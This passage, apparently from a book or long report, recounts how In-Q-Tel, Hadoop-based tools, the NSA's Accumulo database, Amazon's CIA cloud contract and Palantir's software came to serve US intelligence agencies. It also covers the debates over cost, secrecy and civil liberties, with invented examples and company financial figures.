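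Staff, by contrast, shared in the profits. Until about 2007 In-Q-Tel required them to put 10 per cent of their pay into a fund that invested in the same start-ups, according to the Arizona Daily Star. In 2005 it sold investments that had cost $1.96 million for $12 million. The 2001 panel had approved of the fund because it helped In-Q-Tel compete for staff with companies that offered stock options and tied staff to In-Q-Tel's long-term results. But it also gave them a reason to prefer a start-up likely to sell for a high price over one that was merely useful to the CIA.

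In-Q-Tel has always been open about its link to the CIA. Yannuzzi stressed that it was not a front company and that anyone could read its tax filings. Amit Yoran, briefly its chief executive in 2006, told Nextgov's *Risky business* (2006) that it made independent decisions and behaved like a regular venture capitalist. But more than 100 of the 325 investments it had reported by 2016 were secret, even though taxpayers fund it, and regular venture capitalists have no comparable reason for secrecy. Reinert, in the law review comment *In-Q-Tel*, favoured joint research by government and companies but argued that the CIA should not be a venture capitalist.

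### Did its backing change what companies did?

Some founders are certain that In-Q-Tel made a difference. Hadrovic, whose company makes the "Molar Mic", a communication device worn on the teeth, told Fortune (2025) that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel's 2009 investment, but he would not say who buys it.

The main independent assessment of In-Q-Tel is a master's thesis by an Air Force captain. Belko (2004), in *Government Venture Capital*, interviewed 13 of the fund's portfolio companies and concluded that In-Q-Tel had created relationships that would not otherwise have existed. Some of the companies had not been looking for government customers. Others had a suitable product but could not find the right people in the agencies to show it to. The companies valued In-Q-Tel's contacts and its technical approval of their products as well as its money.

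This fits what GAO later heard from companies that avoided defence work, and an introduction to the right CIA office plausibly helped a small firm as much as the investment did. But the evidence is weak, because all 13 companies had taken In-Q-Tel's money, In-Q-Tel helped arrange the interviews, and Belko had no comparison group of similar companies without its backing. Stronger evidence would come from tracking start-ups that In-Q-Tel narrowly rejected and counting how many sold to the agencies anyway. That would require the full list of investments, including the secret ones, and the names of the rejected companies.

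## Hadoop companies and the NSA's Accumulo database

Software like NORA can match and link records only as fast as computers can store and read them. By the late 2000s the intelligence agencies were collecting so much data that storing and reading it had become a problem. They borrowed solutions from Google, Yahoo and other web companies that had already faced it. One was Hadoop, free open-source software released in 2006 that stores and processes large data sets across many ordinary computers. Several start-ups sold support and extra tools for it. The NSA also wrote its own database, Accumulo, to run on Hadoop and gave it away. A Senate committee then tried to restrict Accumulo's use in the rest of the Pentagon.

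### How Hadoop counts

Hadoop can run on thousands of cheap computers, whereas older databases usually ran on one or a few large, expensive ones. It cuts each file into blocks, commonly of 64 or 128 megabytes, and normally keeps three copies of every block on different machines. If a machine breaks down, as often happens in a large cluster, Hadoop replaces the lost copies using those on other machines.

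Hadoop also sends the program to the machines that hold the data, because a small program crosses a network much faster than terabytes of records. One disk reading 100 megabytes a second would take more than 11 days to read 100 terabytes, while a thousand such disks, each reading its own share, would take about 17 minutes.

Programmers first wrote these jobs in a form called MapReduce, which Google had described in 2004. Suppose an agency wants to know how often three telephone numbers, A, B and C, appear in 12 call records, and Hadoop has put four of the records on each of three machines:

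| | Numbers in its records | Count of A | Count of B | Count of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | A, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | B, A, B, B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Machine 3 | C, A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 | 3 |

In the "map" step, each machine reads only its own records and produces the counts in its row. The machines then send their counts of A to one machine, their counts of B to another and their counts of C to a third. In the "reduce" step, each of these machines adds up one column. At most nine counts cross the network, even if each machine holds four billion records. If machine 2 fails halfway through, Hadoop repeats its share of the work on machines that hold copies of its blocks.

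MapReduce works well for questions about a whole collection, such as which numbers appear most often, but it is slow at looking up one person because the job may have to read everything to find a single record. To look up individual records quickly, users needed a database on top of Hadoop.

### Why the CIA wanted to keep everything

Ira "Gus" Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, explained the appeal of such systems at a technology conference in New York in 2013. According to HuffPost's *CIA's Gus Hunt On Big Data*, Hunt said that the value of a piece of information becomes clear only when it can be connected with something that arrives later. Since nobody can connect dots they do not have, he said, the CIA would "try to collect everything and hang on to it forever". He qualified "forever" because storage becomes impractical at some point. He also thought it was nearly possible to compute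 on all the information people generate.

The search for Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi supports part of this argument. The NSA's old intercepts about the two men became important only once somebody knew what to look for, and by then an agency that routinely deleted old data might no longer have had them.

But Hunt's own example, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, fits less well. Abdulmutallab boarded an airliner in December 2009 with a bomb in his underwear, and a White House review found that the CIA already had all the data it needed to identify him. Collecting more would not have helped, though a better way of searching the existing data might have. A larger collection can even make searching harder, because analysts have more coincidences to rule out.

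Hunt said little about privacy. He told the audience that technology was moving faster than the law and that they should be asking what their rights were and who owned their data.

### Cloudera and other general suppliers

Cloudera, the best-known company selling Hadoop, was founded in 2008 by people from Google, Yahoo, Oracle and Facebook. Doug Cutting, one of Hadoop's creators, joined the next year. Anyone could download Cloudera's version of Hadoop for free. The company made its money from support, training and its own software for managing large installations, while its rival Hortonworks concentrated on consulting, according to Fortune (2017).

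Cloudera already had commercial customers when it signed an agreement with In-Q-Tel in February 2011. In the In-Q-Tel announcement, *Cloudera Secures Investment and Technology Development Agreement From IQT* (2011), Cloudera's chief executive, Mike Olson, cited two years of strong adoption by companies. The announcement gave no sum but attributed the investment partly to Hadoop's rapid spread within the government, which suggests that agencies were already using the free software and wanted a company to support it. In-Q-Tel invested again in December 2012, when it joined a $65 million funding round that Global Venturing said was led by the venture capital firm Accel Partners.

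Cloudera's finances became public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Its draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2016), said it aimed its sales at the world's 8,000 largest companies and at large public bodies. According to Maleval's summary of the final figures, *All Facts and Figures on Cloudera, in Data Management Solutions for Analytics* (2017), Cloudera had revenue of $261 million and lost $187 million in the year to January 2017. The large companies brought in 73 per cent of the revenue and the public sector 10 per cent, or about $26 million. No single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent.

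The intelligence agencies' share must have been smaller still, since Cloudera's public-sector total covered all its government customers. More than a quarter of Cloudera's revenue came from outside the United States, according to Constellation Research's *Digging Into Cloudera's IPO Filing*. The chipmaker Intel was the largest shareholder, with 22 per cent, and In-Q-Tel was not among the main shareholders Maleval listed.

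Cloudera's shares rose 20 per cent to $18.10 on their first day of trading in April 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Cloudera's IPO Gets a Warm Wall Street Welcome*). The company was still worth much less than the $4.1 billion that CB Insights, a research firm, had valued it at before the listing. In February 2017, the research firm Gartner had warned that customers could increasingly replace Hadoop with newer processing software and rented cloud storage. Cloudera merged with Hortonworks in January 2019. In 2021 the private equity firms KKR and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice bought it for about $5.3 billion and took it off the stock market.

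In-Q-Tel made similar agreements with other database companies. 10gen, which later renamed itself MongoDB after its main product, made a database that stores documents instead of table rows, so records can have different fields. MongoDB's *10gen Announces Strategic Investment From IQT* listed government, telecommunications, finance and media organisations among its users. Cloudant ran a database service for web and mobile developers and had a background in managing data for physics research. In-Q-Tel's *Cloudant and IQT Sign Agreement to Advance Cloud Database Technology* (2012) described the usual mix of custom development and investment, although Cloudant had already built the product for other customers.

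The creators of Spark, one of the newer programs that Gartner thought threatened Hadoop, founded Databricks. Spark is much faster than MapReduce for work that goes over the same data repeatedly, because it can keep data in memory between steps, while MapReduce writes it to disk. When In-Q-Tel (2016) announced its investment in Databricks, it said the company would supply a cloud-based version of Spark that met the intelligence agencies' requirements.

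When an agency buys a general product, banks and telephone companies pay for most of the product's development, and the supplier can survive the loss of a government contract. But the agency has less influence over what the supplier builds next. A company that gets a tenth of its revenue from all its government customers has little reason to put one agency's unusual needs first.

### Why the NSA built its own database

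In 2008, the NSA was replacing hundreds of single-purpose databases with systems that spread data across thousands of servers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Spinoffs from Spyland* (2014). Its leaders told the agency's computer science researchers to build a version of BigTable, the database Google used to store its index of the web. Google had published BigTable's design in 2006. Programmers elsewhere were already writing open-source versions, including HBase and Cassandra, but none had the security controls the NSA wanted.

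A team led by Adam Fuchs therefore wrote a new database, first called Cloudbase and later Accumulo. It ran on Hadoop but could find individual records quickly. Its main addition to Google's design was cell-level security, which attaches access rules to each value, so two users who run the same query can see different results.

Suppose that Accumulo holds a record on an invented arms dealer, Victor Lanz. Ana may see secret material and intercepted communications. Ben may see secret material and reports from informants. Both ask for everything on Lanz:

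| Field | Value | Who may see it | Ana's result | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Victor Lanz | secret | Victor Lanz | Victor Lanz |
| Telephone | 555-0163 | secret AND intercepts | 555-0163 | – |
| Next meeting | Vienna, 9 May | (secret AND informants) OR director | – | Vienna, 9 May |

Accumulo stores the rule in the third column as a label on the value itself. Each query carries a list of the user's permissions, and the database returns only the values whose labels those permissions satisfy. Ana lacks the permission for informants, so her query does not return the meeting. A query by the agency's director would return it, even without either of the other two permissions.

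Most databases of the time set such rules for whole rows or columns, according to Oren Falkowitz, one of Accumulo's developers. With those databases, an agency worried about exposing the informant might have withheld the whole record on Lanz, or kept a second copy without the meeting and had to update both. With labels on each value, it could share the rest of the record safely, which helped address the 9/11 Commission's complaint that agencies kept records to themselves.

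The labels can also hide a problem, because Ben cannot tell a telephone number he is not allowed to see from one nobody has collected. The FBI analyst who searched in vain for Mihdhar's travel records in June 2001 was in a similar position. If the agency sets Ben's permissions too narrowly, he will miss the connection and will not know to ask for the number.

In the Apache Software Foundation's *Accumulo Proposal*, the NSA's developers warned that the labels were not a complete security solution. Somebody has to label each value correctly, and another system has to check who the user is. Fuchs told MIT Technology Review that much of the technology was there to protect people's rights, and the labels could restrict who sees data about US citizens. But they do not address whether the NSA should have collected that data.

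In 2011 the NSA gave Accumulo's code, some 200,000 lines, to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, including Hadoop. One reason was that when Fuchs's team improved other people's open-source code, it had to find an outsider to submit the change without mentioning the NSA. Releasing Accumulo exposed the programmers' names to foreign spies, but it let outsiders help improve the software. Cutting, by then Cloudera's chief architect, sponsored the proposal at Apache.

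Some people were uncomfortable with the arrangement after newspapers began reporting on the NSA's mass surveillance in June 2013. Slee (2013) asked in *Should the Apache Foundation delist Accumulo?* whether the foundation should keep hosting the software, and quoted a journalist who had called it the "linchpin" of the NSA's data analysis.

### Section 929

The first serious challenge to Accumulo had come from Congress a year earlier. In June 2012 the Senate's armed services committee added section 929 to the annual defence bill. The section would have barred every part of the Pentagon except the NSA from using Accumulo after September 2013, unless the department's chief information officer certified either that no viable commercial open-source database had comparable security, or that Accumulo had itself become a successful open-source project with adequate support from industry. It would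 also have required the NSA to help the developers of HBase, Cassandra and similar databases add Accumulo's security features.

The Senate Armed Services Committee gave its reasons in its report on the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013* (2012), which GovLoop quoted at length. The committee praised the NSA for using open-source software but thought the agency should have added its security features to an existing database. It expected Accumulo to fall behind and cost more, because a database used mainly by the government would attract fewer developers and would not work with tools that companies wrote for other databases. It also feared the problem would spread, because Army intelligence had adopted the NSA's system and the NSA was urging the rest of the Pentagon to do the same.

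Government policy supported the committee's position, since agencies were supposed to buy existing software unless they could show that writing their own was cost-effective. A congressional staff member told Metz (*NSA Mimics Google, Annoys Senate*, 2012) that the committee had encouraged the NSA to build its controls into existing projects and that the agency had declined.

Gunnar Hellekson, a strategist at the open-source company Red Hat, argued against the clause on his blog, A Technology Job Is No Excuse. He agreed that the government should not maintain a duplicate of something it could buy. But he argued that the NSA had found a need that companies were not meeting and had then shared its work with everyone, which made Accumulo commercial software under the purchasing rules, and that Congress should not ban it. He was more worried that officials might extend the test of "adequate industry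 support" to other open-source programs, though proprietary software faced no such test. A reader added that agencies might stop releasing their software if doing so attracted this kind of attention.

Hellekson's employer sold open-source software to the government, and Falkowitz, who also defended Accumulo, had just founded a company to sell it. Still, they had a strong case for the NSA's original decision to build Accumulo. Fuchs later told SiliconANGLE's *From NSA to open source* (2013) that Accumulo and HBase had started at around the same time, with Accumulo designed to take in data quickly and HBase to answer queries quickly. The NSA therefore had no mature alternative to adapt in 2008.

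The committee had a better case about what to do next. The NSA had accepted in its own proposal that HBase might be able to adopt Accumulo's features, though it thought the work would slow both projects. HBase added labels for individual values in 2014, although no law required it.

Section 929 never became law. In December 2012 House and Senate negotiators replaced it with section 936, which did not restrict Accumulo. The new section required the Pentagon to study the large-scale databases and analysis tools on the market and to hold competitions when it bought them. For five years, officials who skipped a competition would have to tell Congress why. In their joint statement, the negotiators noted that the Pentagon had already judged Accumulo a successful open-source project with commercial support.

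But the negotiators kept the committee's broader principle that agencies should avoid government-built software, even if they called it open source, wherever competitive commercial products existed. They also expected the Pentagon to get Accumulo through commercial suppliers in future, which would benefit companies started to supply it.

### Sqrrl

Falkowitz, Fuchs and other former NSA programmers founded such a company, Sqrrl, in 2012. Chris Lynch of the venture capital firm Atlas Venture had read about the release of Accumulo and saw a product that already worked, with security features that banks and hospitals needed. He spent weeks negotiating with the programmers, who could not take mobile phones to work. When they hesitated, Lynch told them he would hire "five kids from MIT" to do it if they refused. Five of the programmers left the agency for $2 million in seed money.

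Sqrrl therefore began in the opposite way to Cloudera, by trying to sell companies a product that the government had paid to develop. It kept quiet during the surveillance scandal of 2013 but then found that its connection to the NSA helped sales. Ely Kahn, another of its founders, said that large companies wanted the same technology as the NSA. SiliconANGLE reported that Sqrrl was still getting a great deal of money from government contracts.

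Fuchs said that the NSA had no system for helping staff who left to start companies and that keeping in touch with former colleagues had been difficult. Sqrrl later concentrated on software that helps companies find intruders in their networks. Amazon bought the company in January 2018 for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services.

### The CIA's contract with Amazon

By then Amazon was already a major supplier to the intelligence agencies. In 2012, while the NSA was promoting the system it had built, the CIA asked companies to provide a cloud service for all the agencies. It wanted a copy of an existing commercial cloud, which the supplier would install and run on government premises. Users could rent computing power as needed, including machines that ran MapReduce. Cloudera's customers usually ran their own clusters, but under this arrangement the cloud company would manage both the machines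 and MapReduce.

Five companies bid, and the CIA chose Amazon in February 2013. Newspapers reported a ten-year deal worth $600 million. GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013) gives $600 million as the ceiling for a base period of about five years, with options to extend the contract to about ten. The ceiling and the bids don't show how much the CIA actually spent.

The CIA compared the bids by pricing a set of sample orders. Amazon's bid came to $148.1 million over the base period and IBM's to $93.9 million. The CIA chose the more expensive bid because it thought Amazon's technology was much better. In particular, IBM's proposal suggested that its existing cloud could not automatically add computers when an agency's own application needed them.

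IBM protested to GAO, which also rules on complaints about federal contracts. Much of the dispute concerned one sample order, for running MapReduce on 100 terabytes of data. Like the other bidders, IBM had first quoted for machines running all year, but its final bid covered only a single run for each order. The CIA calculated that IBM's system could complete 243 runs in a year and raised IBM's price to cover that many.

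In June 2013 GAO upheld part of the protest. It found that the CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price covered, so it could not compare the two bids fairly. It also found that the CIA had relaxed a rule on certifying that software was free of viruses, but only for Amazon. When the CIA agreed to reopen the competition, Amazon sued.

A federal judge ruled for Amazon that October in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013). He held that GAO had failed to ask whether either mistake was the reason IBM lost the contract, and found that IBM had no chance of winning anyway. He also concluded that IBM had changed its final price on purpose, to have grounds for complaint if it lost. He inferred this from the lack of any other explanation in the record, and IBM strongly denied it. IBM said it would appeal, according to Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over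 IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013), but Amazon kept the contract.

The NSA, which had built its own system in 2008, later turned to Amazon too, awarding it a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the NSA reevaluate the bids, as GovCon Wire's *GAO Recommends Review of Microsoft, AWS Bids* reported. The NSA chose Amazon again in 2022.

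### What analysts knew about the new tools

In 2014, officials were unsure how much the agencies had gained from this technology. John Custer, a retired Army general who had been director of intelligence at US Central Command, said the agencies were using only a small part of what Hadoop could do. In Nextgov's *Does the Intelligence Community Really Get Hadoop?*, he guaranteed that 99 per cent of analysts had no idea what it was. He knew of no armed service or intelligence agency that trained data scientists, the specialists who could use it. He thought businesses were far ahead of the agencies in using big data.

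At the time, Custer worked for EMC, which sold data storage, and his 99 per cent was a guess. Ellen McCarthy, the chief operating officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, thought many more analysts knew about Hadoop than he had guessed. She accepted that the agencies might not be keeping pace with companies and that some analysts were resisting the change, but said most were excited by it. She said that five years earlier her own agency had been afraid of having more data, partly because it could not make sense of what it already had.

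Analysts could benefit from Hadoop without knowing its name, just as people use Google without having heard of BigTable. But they needed other programs to query the data. Custer said these would have to handle several languages and search many kinds of database, which he called "graduate-level work". Neither he nor McCarthy gave an example of anything an analyst had discovered using Hadoop.

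## Palantir's software and its first decade with the intelligence agencies

Hadoop and Accumulo could store and search enormous collections of data. But an analyst with only a name or a telephone number still needed a program that could look it up in every database the agency had and show how the results were connected. Palantir set out to sell the agencies such a program. The company's reputation still rests largely on its early work for the CIA, though the two got on less well than Palantir's image suggested.

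### From PayPal to the CIA

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir with Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings. *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data* (Lev-Ram, 2016) traced the company's technology to an algorithm PayPal had developed to detect fraud. Thiel thought similar software could find terrorists.

Attacks are much rarer than fraud, however, and Palantir left the judgement to people. It argued that a computer working alone could not beat an opponent who adapts, and that software should help analysts explore records from many sources. This approach was closer to the link analysis Jonas and Harper favoured than to the automatic searches DARPA had hoped for.

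In 2004 Gettings, a PayPal engineer, built a prototype with two Stanford students, Cohen and Lonsdale. Thiel hired Karp as chief executive. He knew Karp from law school, and Karp had a doctorate in social theory. Venture capital firms showed little interest. According to The Wall Street Journal, Thiel and his venture fund paid most of the initial cost of about $30 million. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million but got no seat on the board.

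In-Q-Tel's introductions probably mattered more than its money. It put Palantir in touch with intelligence analysts, and the company's engineers kept revising the software to meet the analysts' demands. The Wall Street Journal reported that this lasted two years. A British intelligence document gave the period as nearly three, according to The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel’s Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World*, which drew on files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

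Accounts of Palantir's founding differ on several points. The company dates it to 2003, when it registered, while many news reports give 2004, when Karp joined and work on the prototype began. The founders also disagree about whether they always meant to sell to companies. Karp described private customers almost as an afterthought, but Cohen told Stanford students in 2013 that the founders had hoped from early on that big businesses would want the product. Both accounts are consistent with Lev-Ram's report that Palantir sold only to intelligence, law-enforcement and defence agencies until 2010.

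The third disagreement is over who created the software. The Intercept concluded that Palantir created it jointly with American spies, whereas Palantir describes it as its own work. Both accounts could be true if analysts explained what they needed and Palantir's engineers wrote the code. Either way, Palantir kept the product and could sell it to others.

### How an investigation works in Gotham

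Palantir released its first product, Gotham, in 2008. According to Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), which it filed before listing its shares, customers keep their existing databases and Palantir's software connects to them. The software then translates the records into what Palantir calls an ontology, a shared model of objects (such as people, vehicles or events), their properties and the links between them.

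Suppose that soldiers find an unexploded roadside bomb with a timer from a batch numbered 90. An intelligence agency has three relevant records, all invented here, in three separate databases:

| Database | Record | What it becomes in the ontology | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | T. Marek, tel. 555-0127, imported timers, batch 90 | T. Marek – imported – batch 90 | All analysts |
| Bank reports | Tomas Marek, tel. 555-0127, paid $9,000 to Orla Trading | Tomas Marek – paid – Orla Trading | All analysts |
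| Informants' reports | Orla Trading rents a garage at 12 Quay Street | Orla Trading – rents – 12 Quay Street | Analysts cleared for informants' reports |

Before anyone can search these records together, an engineer has to connect the databases and map their fields to the ontology. Marek might appear as a "consignee" in the customs database and a "payer" in the bank's, so the engineer tells the software that both fields contain a person or company.

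The next step is entity resolution. The two Marek records have the same telephone number and compatible names, so the software or an analyst merges them into one person. The entries for Orla Trading in two databases also become a single company.

An analyst called Lena now starts with batch 90 and asks for everything linked to it. She finds Marek, then the company he paid, then the garage. None of the three databases contained the whole chain. Lena can view it as a network diagram, put the events on a timeline or show the places on a map.

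Her colleague Omar, who is not cleared to see informants' reports, runs the same search. His chain ends at Orla Trading because the software checks his permissions against each piece of data, much as Accumulo does.

Before sending anyone to Quay Street, Lena can open each link to see the original record behind it and how the software derived the link. Palantir calls this history "provenance". If she finds that 555-0127 belongs to a shop where both a Tomas Marek and a Teodor Marek work, she can undo the merge, and nothing then connects the timers with the garage. A less careful analyst might have accepted the whole chain because of one telephone number.

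The software also logs what Lena and Omar do. An official with no technical training can use a separate screen to see who has looked up Marek or to check for unusual activity.

Lena's search was an example of link analysis. Palantir also advertises that Gotham can find "patterns hidden deep within datasets", which sounds more like pattern-based data mining. The kind of analysis depends partly on how a customer uses the product, so knowing only that an agency uses Palantir reveals little about what it is doing.

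The software impressed analysts at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. After watching Palantir solve an invented terrorism case at a 2008 conference, they called it "extremely sophisticated and mature" and thought building their own equivalent would take an enormous effort. One user later wrote that it had cut the time for a first analysis of three days' activity by at least half. GCHQ's staff wrote these assessments for one another in secret, which makes them better evidence than Palantir's marketing. They describe the software's speed and the staff's enthusiasm for it, but they don't show whether the conclusions were right.

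In 2011 a GCHQ staff committee worried that the software made it easier for analysts to follow too many lines of inquiry and lose sight of the question they had to answer. The committee suggested hiding some features until analysts had the skill to use them.

### Foundry, Apollo and AIP

Palantir later adapted the same approach for other customers. Its main products now are:

| Product | What it does |
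|---|---|
| Gotham | Helps intelligence, military and police users investigate people, places and events, and plan operations |
| Foundry | Joins an organisation's data in one place for analysis and day-to-day decisions; released in 2016 for companies, though government agencies also use it |
| Apollo | Installs and updates Palantir's software, including on classified networks with no connection to the internet |
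| AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform) | Connects large language models to a customer's data and systems; launched in 2023 |

A car company, for instance, may store an airbag's serial number in one system and its supplier in another. Palantir says a safety engineer deciding on a recall needs to connect that number with the supplier, the version of the part and every other vehicle that has the same part. Foundry represents these as linked objects, as Gotham does with Marek and his payment. By 2020 an aviation version that Palantir ran with Airbus connected data from more than 100 airlines and 9,000 aircraft.

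A language model can also use the ontology to work with these records. Suppose a factory manager asks AIP what to do about a late delivery of brakes. The model turns the question into a search for the orders that need those brakes. The platform runs the search with the manager's access permissions and gives the results to the model. The model then suggests an action from a list the company has defined, such as moving stock from another warehouse. If the manager approves, the platform makes the change in the company's stock system and records it.

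The company therefore doesn't have to give the model details of how the stock system works, and it can limit which data and actions the model can use. But these limits don't ensure that the model's suggestions are sensible. If an engineer mapped two kinds of brake to the same object, the model could send the wrong part while following every rule. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, applies similar methods to military targets.

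By late 2026 Palantir was also promoting what it called "sovereign AI", in which customers adapt openly available models with their own data and keep control of the result. According to 6ix's automated transcript, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Palantir told investors that the defence company L3Harris had built a model that outperformed the leading commercial model it had been using, in under 48 hours and at 95 per cent lower cost. These results were preliminary, and Palantir chose which customers' results to present.

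### Free pilots and years of losses

Palantir sends what it calls forward-deployed engineers to work at customers' offices, where they connect databases, look for problems the software might solve and adapt it. They also rotate back to product development, so a feature that one customer needed can become part of the product for everyone. This approach repeats what Palantir did with intelligence analysts in its early years, but it requires a lot of expensive staff.

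Unlike a contractor on a cost-plus contract, Palantir paid for much of this work itself. It generally ran the first pilot at its own expense, with no promise of a contract, so an agency's staff could see the product work before the agency had to find money for it in the budget. Palantir lost money on new customers in the hope that they would buy more later.

The 2020 filing shows how this worked. Palantir sorted its customers into three groups at the end of each year:

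| Group | Palantir's definition | Revenue in 2019 | Contribution in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Paid less than $100,000 in the year | $0.6 million | Loss of $65.4 million |
| Expand | Paid more than $100,000, but cost Palantir more than they paid | $176.3 million | Loss of 43 per cent of revenue |
| Scale | Paid more than $100,000, and more than they cost | $565.7 million | Gain of 55 per cent of revenue |

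"Contribution" is revenue minus the costs of running the software and of sales and marketing, not counting pay in shares. Research and general overheads are not deducted, so a customer could make a positive contribution while the company as a whole lost money.

Palantir put a customer in the last row's group only if it had made a gain on that customer, so the gain in that row is not evidence that the model works. The results for the first half of 2020 are more informative. Palantir went from a loss of 43 per cent to a gain of 35 per cent on the customers in the middle group. Customers in the first group paid $18.8 million, with a quarter of them accounting for 65 per cent of it, but Palantir still lost $13.9 million on the group.

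Investors have long argued over whether Palantir is a software company, which can sell one product many times, or a consultancy, which needs more staff for each new customer. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) found that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 67 per cent in 2019, which is typical of software, but that sales and marketing used up almost all of that gross profit. Palantir counted the salaries of staff who ran pilot projects as sales and marketing, so its gross margin did not reflect the cost of some of the work that most resembles consulting.

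Palantir said in 2020 that it was becoming less dependent on such work. It reported that the average time to install its software and start working with a customer had fallen more than fivefold in a year, to 14 days. But it had lost about $580 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and its accumulated losses had reached nearly $4 billion by June 2020. It had told Lev-Ram in 2016 that it expected to be profitable by 2017, but it did not report a quarterly profit until February 2023.

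Palantir told Lev-Ram that it had brought in more than $1 billion in 2014, but this figure was probably bookings, the amount customers had agreed they might spend, rather than revenue. According to the later filing, the company's revenue from 2008 to 2019 totalled only $3.4 billion, of which $1.3 billion came in the last two years. Palantir also left government contracts with ceilings totalling $2.6 billion out of the filing's estimate of future income, because the agencies had not yet decided how much to fund.

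### Palantir's finances in 2020 and 2026

In 2020 Palantir depended on a few large customers. It had 125 customers in the first half of the year, and the top twenty had supplied 67 per cent of its revenue in 2019. Sixty per cent of that year's revenue came from outside the United States.

| | 2019 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $743 million (full year) | $2.31 billion (three months) |
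| Share from the United States | 40 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Share from companies, worldwide | 53 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| Average revenue from the top twenty customers | $24.8 million a year | $146 million over the previous 12 months |

In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's revenue from US companies exceeded its revenue from the US government for the first time, with $984 million from companies and $953 million from the government (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). David Glazer, Palantir's chief financial officer, called this a critical milestone. A year earlier, the company had earned $486 million from the government and $397 million from companies.

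US companies now pay Palantir more than the US government does, but the change is smaller than it sounds. When foreign customers are included, companies provided just over half of worldwide revenue, based on figures in *U.S. Companies Now Pay Palantir More Than the U.S. Government* (Ehsan, 2026). Companies had provided about three-quarters of revenue in early 2016, by Palantir's own account, and 53 per cent in 2019. Their share then fell to 46 per cent in the first half of 2020, according to Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public*. The government's spending also grew, nearly doubling in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

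Palantir still grows by turning small trials into large contracts, though some customers now pay for the trial. In the 2026 call, its executives described a sports company that went from a $1.6 million pilot to a deal worth about $21 million a year. Existing customers were spending 65 per cent more than a year earlier, but the total value of new contracts rose by only 6 per cent. Glazer said that customers were signing shorter contracts while they tried new AI tools, and that he expected longer and larger ones to follow. Ehsan pointed out that this was only a forecast.

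### The "recalcitrant" CIA

Palantir's image as the intelligence agencies' favourite supplier helped it win corporate customers. But in August 2015 Karp told staff that the CIA was "recalcitrant" and might not like Palantir. He also said the company and the NSA had parted ways and he was happy about it. BuzzFeed News obtained an internal video of the remarks for its article *Palantir’s Relationship With The Intelligence Community Has Been Worse Than You’d Think*. Karp thought the US government tolerated Palantir "because nothing else works".

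By then the software was well established at the CIA. According to three people who knew about the relationship, the trouble came partly from publicity, especially the story that Palantir had helped find Osama bin Laden. BuzzFeed News traced the story to one paragraph in Mark Bowden's 2012 book *The Finish*. Bowden wrote that the software would help make special forces effective hunters, but did not say whether or how anyone used it in the bin Laden raid. A newspaper columnist then wrote that the technology was "known to have been key", and Palantir posted the column on its website.

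Whether the story is true is secret. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer, said almost any contractor could probably make a similar claim, because so many had some part in the work. When Lev-Ram asked Karp about the story, he neither confirmed nor denied it. The company therefore benefited from a rumour that nobody could check, although the rumour annoyed the customer it concerned.

After a Forbes article in 2013, the CIA considered cancelling its contract with Palantir but decided that the company's work would be too hard to replace, according to one anonymous source who knew about the discussion. If that account is accurate, this is an early case of vendor lock-in. It also suggests that the software was useful, since an agency could easily drop a product that nobody relied on.

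### Palantir and the NSA's data

The NSA was never as important a customer. Two people told BuzzFeed News that Palantir had done pilot work there but had not won a full contract. The NSA had plenty of its own programmers, who had built Accumulo. People who knew Palantir's software also said it worked better with reports from human sources, which were the CIA's speciality, than with intercepted communications.

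Snowden's files complicate this account. The Intercept reported in 2017 that analysts had used Palantir with XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching emails, web browsing and other internet traffic collected around the world. An analyst could, for example, use XKEYSCORE to find every internet address in Moscow and Tehran that had visited a particular website. A tool called XKEYSCORE Helper then moved the results into Palantir, where the analyst could map them and look for connections.

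Most of the detailed evidence concerns GCHQ, which shared the NSA's data. It includes a guide to the helper tool, training instructions and nearly all the code of Kite, a program for importing data into Palantir. The evidence about the NSA itself is thinner, mainly references in its internal encyclopaedia to programs with names such as "Palantir Classification Helper". The two reports are therefore compatible, because an allied agency could use Palantir heavily on NSA data while the NSA ran only pilots. The software may still have played a part in the NSA's surveillance without a full NSA contract.

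Karp gave a simpler account on a podcast in September 2025, which The Intercept (2025) compared with the documents. He called Palantir "the single worst technology to use to abuse civil liberties" and said this was why it could never get the NSA or the FBI to buy its product. He was wrong about the FBI, where Palantir won significant business, and he had told staff in 2015 how "we got the FBI". His claim about the NSA is closer to the truth, but the people who spoke to BuzzFeed News gave different reasons for the lack of a contract.

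### Does the software protect civil liberties?

Palantir argues that better analysis reduces the need for mass surveillance. Thiel told Lev-Ram that the government was collecting more data than it could analyse and that, if Palantir helped it make sense of the data, it "could end indiscriminate surveillance". Palantir also argues that access rules and audit logs let an agency limit what its staff see and catch those who break the rules.

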